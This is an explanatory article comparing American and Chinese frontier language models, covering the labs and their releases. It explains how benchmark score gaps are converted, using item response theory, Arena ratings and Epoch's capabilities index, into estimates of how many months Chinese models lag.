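# US and Chinese frontier AI models compared: coding, agentic tasks and the lag between them

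## Which labs are competing, and what do they release?

A large language model is a program that writes text, including code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. The American companies have far more money and computing power, but Chinese models come close to theirs on some tests and trail by months on others. In estimates published in 2026, the lag ranges from zero to about a year.

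### How labs build and run a model

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Its context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking has a context window of 256,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 words by Shah's (2025) estimate in *Moonshot debuts Kimi K2 Thinking, Claims to surpass GPT-5 in agentic AI*. The newest Chinese flagships have context windows of a million tokens.

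The largest models have trillions of parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion. For each token, a routing step picks a few sub-networks, or "experts", so only 71 billion parameters (about 3%) are active, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active share largely determines how much computation each token takes. Neither is a good guide to quality. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3, but beat it on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported from Z.ai's launch figures.

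Training has two stages. In pre-training, the lab runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters to improve its guesses at the next token. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, a mix of web pages, documents and custom-generated mathematics and code, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3 series from Alibaba debuts with benchmark results matching top competitors* (2025). Post-training is everything after that. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as repairing software, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. Post-training can also include distillation, or training on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. US labs accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models on a large scale.

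A lab can post-train the same base model again and release the result under a new version number. Z.ai said in August 2026, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more computing power used for post-training, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Chinese models released in quick succession may therefore share a base model.

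A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Longer reasoning often helps on hard problems but costs more. Qwen4-Max can use up to 262,144 tokens for these steps. Users can choose among three levels of effort, so the same model can get different scores on one test.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or files. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K2 Thinking could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and budget is called the harness, and changing it can change the model's score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, says in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that its results on SWE-bench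 Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' results. It attributes the gap to differences in instructions, harness and token budget. The wording of the prompt can also affect the score. On CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

### The American labs

OpenAI has the largest audience of the labs here with public user figures. It says almost 1 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool*. It sells each generation in several sizes. In the GPT-6 family, Astra is the most capable, while Sol and Luna are faster and cheaper, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*.

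Former OpenAI researchers and executives founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. It was valued at roughly $350 billion by November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.5 as pace of AI development accelerates* (2025). Anthropic now releases its top models in pairs, with Fable available to general customers and Mythos only to verified organisations in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

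Google can put its Gemini models into products that people already use. For example, subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month can select Gemini 4 Carbon in Google Search, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

Meta is known for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. In July 2026 it launched its first paid API (an interface that lets customers' software call a model) with Muse Spark 1.1. The newsletter Interconnects guesses that Elon Musk's xAI, which it calls SpaceXAI, takes much less time than OpenAI or Anthropic to release a finished model, and is closer to the Chinese labs' pace. No lab publishes how long this takes.

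### The Chinese labs

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, competes hard on price. Its discount on V4.1 Flash in September 2026 was so steep that shares in Alibaba, Z.ai and another developer, MiniMax, plummeted in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. In October, DeepSeek's servers were unreachable for about five hours, which some experts blamed on a shortage of computing power.

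Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. It recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in August 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). That valuation is a seventh of what Anthropic's was a year earlier.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. CAISI puts its market value at $7 billion on listing and $65 billion by mid-July, against 2025 revenue of $105 million. Interconnects argues that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic because the scores move its share price.

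Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years, according to Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, develops the Doubao models and chatbot, but none of its releases are compared below. Xiaomi, best known for smartphones, publishes the MiMo models, which DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) lists among the open models now widely used in Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices.

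### Open weights and closed access

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it, while a closed model is available only through its developer or the developer's partners. A company that downloads the weights doesn't depend on one supplier and keeps control of its data. But a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs very powerful hardware, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte per parameter, 3 trillion parameters take up about 3,000 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of ten Nvidia Rubin accelerators with 288 gigabytes each. Most users of the largest open-weight models will therefore rent them rather than run them on their own hardware.

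OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed and earn money from subscriptions, business licences and fees per token. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist whom DW interviewed, says that releasing model weights openly lets Chinese labs enlist developers around the world to test and improve their models. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, had a more direct commercial reason. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing for their finished products. By January 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, making Qwen the most downloaded model family there, ahead of Llama.

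Alibaba has since moved away from open release for its top models. Jordamøn traces the change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became its first major model to launch without open weights. Qwen4-Max also launched without them in November 2026, with smaller open versions promised for later. Meanwhile, the American company Thinking Machines Lab has released a small open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, that competes with Alibaba's small Qwen models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Among the strongest models, the Chinese ones are still mostly open and the American ones mostly closed.

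Open release creates a security risk, because whoever hosts the weights can remove the safeguards. Moonshot responded by removing cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81% on the company's own cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. No outsider has confirmed those numbers. If they are right, some of the cybersecurity gap between a Chinese open-weight model and a US closed one is deliberate.

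Open weights also make models easier to test. CAISI ran the Z.ai and DeepSeek models on its own servers but had to use cloud services to reach the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Testers can also keep using downloaded weights after the developer stops selling the model. This already matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because DeepSeek has redirected requests for it to the newer V4.1 Flash since 14 September 2026 and will continue to do so until V4.1 Pro launches (DeepSeek, 2026).

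### The releases

A model may be released in stages, on different dates. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. DeepSeek (2026) lists a preview of V4 on 24 April and the general release of V4 Pro on 13 August, 111 days later. Google showed Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders in late October and opened it to paying customers on 10 November, the date of its announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Sources can also give different dates for the same event, as with the release of GLM-5.2, which CAISI dates to 16 June and Interconnects to 22 June.

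These choices matter because the lag is the time between the first US model and the first Chinese model to reach the same level. The table uses the earliest date that anyone outside the lab had access to a model, including previews. For GLM-5.2, it uses CAISI's date. The table pairs each Chinese model with a leading US release from about the same time. The closest pair is GPT-5.5, whose release Mint covered in *GPT-5.5 launched*, and the DeepSeek V4 preview, which were released one day apart.

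| Chinese model | First access | Weights | US release of the same period | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Open | OpenAI o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek for R1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Open | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Shah; Storyboard18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 (preview) | Open | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | DeepSeek; Mint |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Open | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | CAISI; Axios |
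| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Open, planned for 27 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | Axios; Hindustan Times |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Open, planned for two weeks later | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Interconnects for GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026 | Open | GPT-6 Astra, early September 2026 | DeepSeek; OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | Open, planned by 4 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, late October 2026 (limited) | The Tribune; Keverenge |
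| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | TecAdmin; Business Today |

Models in the same row of the table came out at about the same time but are not necessarily equally capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, six months before the model beside GLM-5.2 in the table. US labs also sometimes withhold their best models from general release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it limited Mythos to selected companies.

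Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, again building on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The larger GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, was due that month but did not appear. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027.

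### Did the American lead disappear?

Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests (building the visible part of websites and apps) run by Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between competing answers. In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 40% less. Just that spring, CAISI had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the US frontier. After K3 came out, Axios declared that America's commanding lead was gone, which goes further than this evidence. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship only until June, and Axios itself wrote that K3 had caught up with the US frontier of "just weeks ago".

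Four months later Tom's Hardware described Chinese models as up to nine months behind. That figure is partly a forecast. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models trailed by three to six months, and assumes that US defences against distillation will slow Chinese labs further. The article also cites the research organisation Epoch AI, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

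US labs released several stronger models between the two articles, so the US lead may have nearly disappeared in July and then grown again. Or it may never have shrunk that much, and K3 merely did well on tests that cover a narrow part of what models do. Broad measurements from July should show K3 nearly level with the best US models if the first account is right, and months behind them if the second is.

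## How is a difference in scores turned into a lag in months?

Evaluators state the distance between US and Chinese models in points, per cent, odds or months, and the unit can make the same distance look large or small. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported an 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of selected benchmarks, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. In April of that year, press reports on Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. CAISI estimated that spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Months mean the same thing on every test, unlike points, whose meaning depends on the index. But evaluators derive every figure in months from a set of scores, so it is only as reliable as those scores.

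### Ability, difficulty and odds

A benchmark score depends on how capable the model is and on how hard the tasks are. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the two separately. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and works out each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks. For V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and a simple version of the method:

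p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty.

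The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model that solves a task 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. In the IRT model the odds equal e^(θ − δ). The difficulty cancels out when we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, so the ratio depends only on their difference in ability. CAISI sets its published scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

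On this scale, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high as V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). Each score has a 95% confidence interval of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 has odds of 14 to 1 and solves it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves an easier task 95% of the time (19 to 1), GPT-5.5 has odds of about 268 to 1 and solves it 99.6% of the time. The table adds a few more cases.

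| V4 Pro solves the task | GPT-5.5 solves it | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 12.5% | 11.5 points |
| 21% | 79% | 58 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 95% | 99.6% | 4.6 points |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |

The same difference in ability can therefore produce a score gap of less than one point or of 58 points. The gap is widest on tasks of medium difficulty and shrinks on tasks that are too easy or too hard for both models.

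A small gap on easy tasks can still matter when a job has many steps. On tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 95% of the time, it fails one time in 20, while GPT-5.5 fails about one time in 270. If a job consists of 20 such steps and any failure ruins it, V4 Pro would finish 36% of the time and GPT-5.5 would finish 93% of the time.

The factor of 14 applies to single tasks, not benchmark averages. When calculated from the average scores in CAISI's table, GPT-5.5's odds are only one to five times V4 Pro's, excluding one mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 got a perfect score. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro solved half of a benchmark's tasks 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, it would average 50%, and GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds on every task, would average only 56%. The discrepancy may also mean that a single ability score doesn't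 describe these two models very well.

### When the test is too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. CAISI's mathematics tests are saturated. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of competition problems for high-school students. But on PortBench, where models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro scored 44%.

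Saturated tests shrink the gap between models in any simple average. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of 14 points across all nine benchmarks in CAISI's April evaluation, but by 21 points without the three mathematics tests. Adding easy tests to an index can therefore narrow the measured gap even though the models haven't changed.

When scores are near the maximum, chance can change which model ranks higher. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025, another high-school mathematics test, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. The test has 58 problems, so the gap is less than two problems and within the margin of error. Z.ai's own prompt made more difference than this gap. On PortBench, by contrast, Mythos Preview scored 80.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%.

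IRT handles saturation better than an average does. It assigns a low difficulty to tasks that nearly every model solves, and one more success on such a task is weak evidence of how far apart two strong models are. But if all the tasks are too easy, many values of θ fit the results about equally well and the confidence interval widens.

A short test has a similar effect. When the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability, they had results from only one suitable benchmark, with 41 tasks. K3's interval is therefore wider than those of the other models, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains.

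### What does a 2.7% lead mean?

Stanford's 2.7% gap comes from Arena's ranking by popular vote. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

That percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Arena scores work like Elo ratings in chess, where only the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A 39-point lead gives odds of 10^(39/400), or 1.25 to 1, so Opus 4.6 should win about 56% of its comparisons with the ByteDance model, leaving ties aside. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena score would reduce the lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, but the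 expected win rate would stay at 56%. On the present scale, even a model that beat ByteDance's in ten comparisons out of eleven would lead by only 27%.

The problem is easier to see in school tests. Smarter Balanced, which develops tests for US schools, uses an IRT scale that generally runs from −4 to +4 with a mean of zero, according to its *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*. Calculating the percentage by which a student is better than average on that scale would mean dividing by zero.

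The Next Web also wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2023 figures are differences in scores on several benchmarks, while the 2.7% is a fraction of an Arena rating, so the two can't be compared directly. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1 trailed the best US model by 0.4% in February 2025, a figure with the same problem. On a rating of around 1,400, that would be less than 6 points, which means the US model would win 51% of comparisons. Arena's voters did find the models close, but the evidence for this is the win rates rather than the percentages.

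Percentages make more sense when a score of zero means that a model solved nothing, but they can still mislead because a writer can choose to compare either the points earned or the points lost. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). If these scores are out of 100, DeepSeek's model earned 3% fewer points than Anthropic's but lost 14% more.

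### From points to months

The usual, backward-looking lag is how long ago the best US models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. The simplest way to measure it is to find an earlier US model with about the same score. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. V4 Pro's preview came out eight and a half months later, on 24 April 2026, which is close to CAISI's estimate of "about 8 months".

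The lag in months depends on how fast the leader was improving as well as on how far ahead it is, so it can lengthen when the leader slows down, even if the gap in points does not grow. If GPT-5 also scored about 800 on CAISI's scale, the US frontier gained about 460 points in those eight and a half months, or 54 a month. If US labs had taken twice as long to gain the same 460 points, V4 Pro would have been 17 months behind, though its odds against GPT-5.5 on every task would have been the same.

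An exact match is rare because labs release models only every few weeks or months. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares several ways to estimate Kimi K3's lag without one. It first estimates K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single ability score for each model, at 155.5, which is between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

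Counting from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored just above K3, gives a lag of 4.4 months. This is an underestimate, because US labs must have passed K3's level some time before they released a better model. Counting from GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored just below K3, gives 5.3 months, an overestimate because US labs had not yet released a model at K3's level. A third estimate assumes steady progress between the two releases and counts from the date when a straight line between their scores would have crossed K3's score of 155.5. This also gives 5.3 months, because K3 scored barely higher than GPT-5.3-Codex.

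Another method is to fit a trend line to each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, which gave 6.1 months for K3. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they don't depend on a single pair of models and show whether the gap is growing. CAISI also fits straight lines, using only models that beat every earlier model from their own country, starting with OpenAI's o1. But a trend line is slow to reflect a sudden jump. If K3 was such a jump, as Axios believed, the line would overstate China's lag in July.

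The estimated lag also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the scores. The Artificial Analysis index can't rise in a straight line forever because it stops at 100, so scaling01 fitted an S-shaped curve to its scores. The blogger also predicted K3's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score and got 158.3, almost 3 points higher than the ECI later calculated from benchmark results. OpenAI's models were gaining 14.3 ECI points a year in the same analysis, so that difference equals more than two months of progress at their pace.

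### A worked example: Kimi K2 Thinking

The ECI combines whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The method can therefore give more influence to benchmarks that separate models well, and it works even when some models haven't been run on every benchmark. This scale is also arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed by Epoch at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

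Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025, has an ECI of 145.05 in an Epoch AI table whose newest models date from December 2025. Two OpenAI models with similar scores, o4-mini (144.92) and o3 (146.76), came out on 16 April 2025, which puts K2 Thinking about 6.7 months behind. The lag is 7.4 months if counted from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.03 and came out on 25 March. Interpolating between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 to estimate when US models reached 145.05 gives 7.2 months.

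The lag here depends little on the choice of method but a lot on uncertainty in the score. K2 Thinking's confidence interval runs from 142.80 to 146.99. The next table shows the lag calculated at each end of that interval, using only US models that set a record when they came out.

| K2 Thinking's true ECI, if it were | Counting from the US record just below | Counting from the US record just above |
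|---|---|---|
| 142.80 | o1, December 2024: 10.6 months | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025: 7.4 months |
| 145.05 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025: 7.4 months | o3, April 2025: 6.7 months |
| 146.99 | o3, April 2025: 6.7 months | Grok 4, July 2025: 3.9 months |

About 4 points of uncertainty in one model's score can therefore put the lag anywhere from 4 to almost 11 months. This range treats the US scores as exact, although o3's interval runs from 144.48 to 148.80. The lag for a single model is best given as a range of several months, and estimates of six and eight months may be consistent with each other.

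A model's lag can also differ from its country's. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking had already reached 145.26 on 25 July 2025, only 3.3 months after o3 or 4.0 after Gemini 2.5 Pro, so China's lag at this level was about half of Moonshot's. CAISI (2025) called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but the capability results it published with that judgement include no Qwen model. K2 Thinking and Qwen3-235B Thinking are 0.2 points apart in Epoch's table, far too little to tell which was better.

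China's lag then grew from 3.3 months, because each day without a new Chinese high score adds a day to it. The best Chinese score hardly moved between July and November (Qwen3-Max reached 145.28 in September), so China was again about 6.7 months behind on the day K2 Thinking appeared. The measured lag is therefore lower just after a strong Chinese release than just before it. Epoch avoids this effect of timing by calculating the lag for every day and averaging the results. It counts scores within 1 point of each other as equal.

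The single score also averages over subjects in which K2 Thinking compared very differently with other models. In Epoch's table it scores 2 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. In CAISI's tests it beat Opus 4 84.3% to 66.7% on OTIS-AIME 2025, a mathematics test, but lost 56.2% to 66.7% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Under the one-parameter model, the more capable of two AI models should be more likely to succeed at every task. These results don't fit that, so an AI model can have a longer lag in software than in mathematics.

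### Looking forward

The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If both countries' scores rise at constant rates, the backward-looking lag is the gap in points divided by the leader's rate, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's rate. Suppose the US is 10 points ahead and gains 20 points a year, while China gains 10. China is then six months behind on the backward-looking measure but needs a year to reach today's US level.

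The length of a forecast lag also depends on the starting date. scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches an ECI of 161, the blogger's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, but less than 8 months after the launch of K3, when scaling01 made the forecast.

Political arguments about the lead often need the forward-looking number. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies' lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody he asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough. If US labs stopped at today's level, the time Chinese labs needed to catch up would depend on their own speed, whereas the seven or eight months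 that evaluators usually report reflect how fast US labs moved in the past.

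## How far behind do the overall indexes put Chinese models?

Epoch AI and CAISI both convert scores from many subjects into a lag in months, and their estimates for 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind. Results vary far more among indexes that report only scores. The best Chinese model trailed the US leader by 3% on LiveBench in October and by 28% on the Artificial Analysis index in November. Much of the variation comes from which tests an index includes, how it weights them and what counts as catching up, though both countries also released new models that autumn.

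### Epoch AI's seven-month average

Epoch AI's longest comparison uses its Capabilities Index (ECI) and covers 2023 to December 2025. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months, averaged over every day in that period. The lag ranged from four months to 14, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. American models held the top score throughout.

No Chinese model in that table beat OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so by the end of December the lag had grown to eight and a half months. Epoch has since revised its scores, raising DeepSeek V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, from 144.6 points to 146.5. That puts it within a point of both o3 and xAI's Grok 4. Epoch's first comparison would have counted a gap that small as level. By that rule, V3.2 had caught up with every US model before GPT-5, and the lag at the end of December was less than five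 months. Small revisions to a few scores therefore shortened the lag by almost four months.

Chinese scores rose quickly in early 2026. Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January, and GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 reached 149.9 and 151.6 in April. K2.6 scored between GPT-5 (150), then eight months old, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. But the US record also rose, from 154.2 at the start of the year to 159.4 when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Both countries gained about 5 points, so the gap was nearly 8 points in both January and May.

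### Four months or six?

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. This is almost a comparison of China with the US, because the top open-weight models in that period were Chinese and the top closed ones were American. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) and by an average of four months.

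Those two figures seem inconsistent. scaling01 measured OpenAI's models gaining 14.3 points a year, and at that pace US labs need almost seven months to gain 8 points.

The difference comes from Epoch's generous test for catching up. Epoch repeatedly resamples its benchmark results at random, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates every model's ECI each time. An open model counts as level with an earlier US model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Epoch therefore matches each open model with the most recent US model that isn't clearly better, which is often newer than the one with the closest score. When Epoch required the open model's main ECI estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

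Six months is the better estimate of the typical lag in early 2026, and four is close to the shortest lag consistent with the data. The strict rule can also overstate the lag. GLM-5.1 missed GPT-5's score by 0.06 points, far less than the uncertainty in either model's ability, but it counts as eight months behind under that rule because GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

Epoch says its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and because US labs don't always release their best models, as with Claude Mythos Preview. If scaling01's estimate of 161 for that model is right, the gap with Kimi K2.6 was 9.4 points rather than 7.8. Epoch's table also has no ECI for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the comparison may have missed the best open-weight model of late April and May.

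Epoch later estimated that GLM-5.3, released in August, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, according to Tom's Hardware. That gap is close to Epoch's strict estimate for the spring.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new ECI record of 174, which *The Epoch Brief* reported was above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The score is 18.5 points higher than scaling01's July estimate for Kimi K3. That difference isn't the current gap between the countries, because Chinese labs had released several models since K3. The newsletter gives no score for any of them.

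### CAISI's eight months, then six

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind covers five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weights each area equally, so its one abstract-reasoning test counts as much as its three mathematics tests together. V4 Pro was almost level in mathematics, but it scored 46% on the abstract-reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5.

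Simple averages of CAISI's published scores show how much the weighting matters. They are cruder than the item response theory (IRT) estimate CAISI used to measure the lag, but easier to break down.

| How the scores are averaged | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine benchmarks equally | 86.6 | 72.1 | 14.4 points |
| All five subject areas equally | 83.1 | 63.1 | 20.0 points |
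| Only software, science and mathematics, equally | 88.4 | 79.1 | 9.3 points |

Based on the same two models' results, an index that leaves out cybersecurity and abstract reasoning would show less than half the gap of one that weights all five areas equally.

CAISI's next broad evaluation found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which implies a lag of about six months in June. Less than two months earlier, V4 Pro had been eight months behind, which suggests that Chinese labs were catching up fast.

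The benchmark scores give less support for this. CAISI listed both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on eight benchmarks. On seven of them, the two models were within about 2 points of each other, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on two of those seven. The exception was a set of hacking challenges, on which GLM-5.2 scored 39% and CAISI estimated 32% for V4 Pro. The July results also leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests in the spring. So some of the two-month improvement may come from the change of tests, and much of the rest from cybersecurity.

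Cybersecurity is also where CAISI and its British counterpart agree most closely. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. UK AISI found the same match using its own 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. It estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. The lag was somewhat longer on multi-step simulated attacks.

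Kimi K3, which prompted talk in July that the US lead had vanished, has no overall estimate from CAISI. UK AISI and CAISI initially tested only its cyber skills, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest US models. These results don't show whether K3 matches US models in other areas.

### Artificial Analysis, from 3 points to 18

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was the most favorable to Chinese models in the summer. In August it combined nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. The Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 by 7 points in two months, and it cost $0.68 per task, compared with $2.34 for Opus 5.

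These scores imply that K3 was at most about six weeks behind the best US models. scaling01 noted that when K3 came out on 16 July, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above it. Fable 5 had come out in June and Sol on 9 July, so no US model in the ranking scored higher than K3 until June. scaling01's estimates of K3's lag on Epoch's index were longer, at four to six months.

By late September, GLM-5.3 had 45 points on version 4.3 of the index, Kimi K3 had 44, and the new leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. The gap between GLM-5.3 and the leader had grown from 3 points to 13.

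Neither Chinese model had changed, so their falls of 15 and 16 points came entirely from the new version. It is harder to tell how much of the growth in the gap came from the new version and how much from Opus 5.5. If the new version had lowered every model's score by the same amount, GLM-5.3 would have scored 45, 3 points behind Opus 5 at 48. Opus 5.5 would then have had to improve on Opus 5 by 10 points in about two months to account for the whole change. That is a lot for one release, so the new version probably widened the gap too. Measuring by how much would require a US model's scores on both versions.

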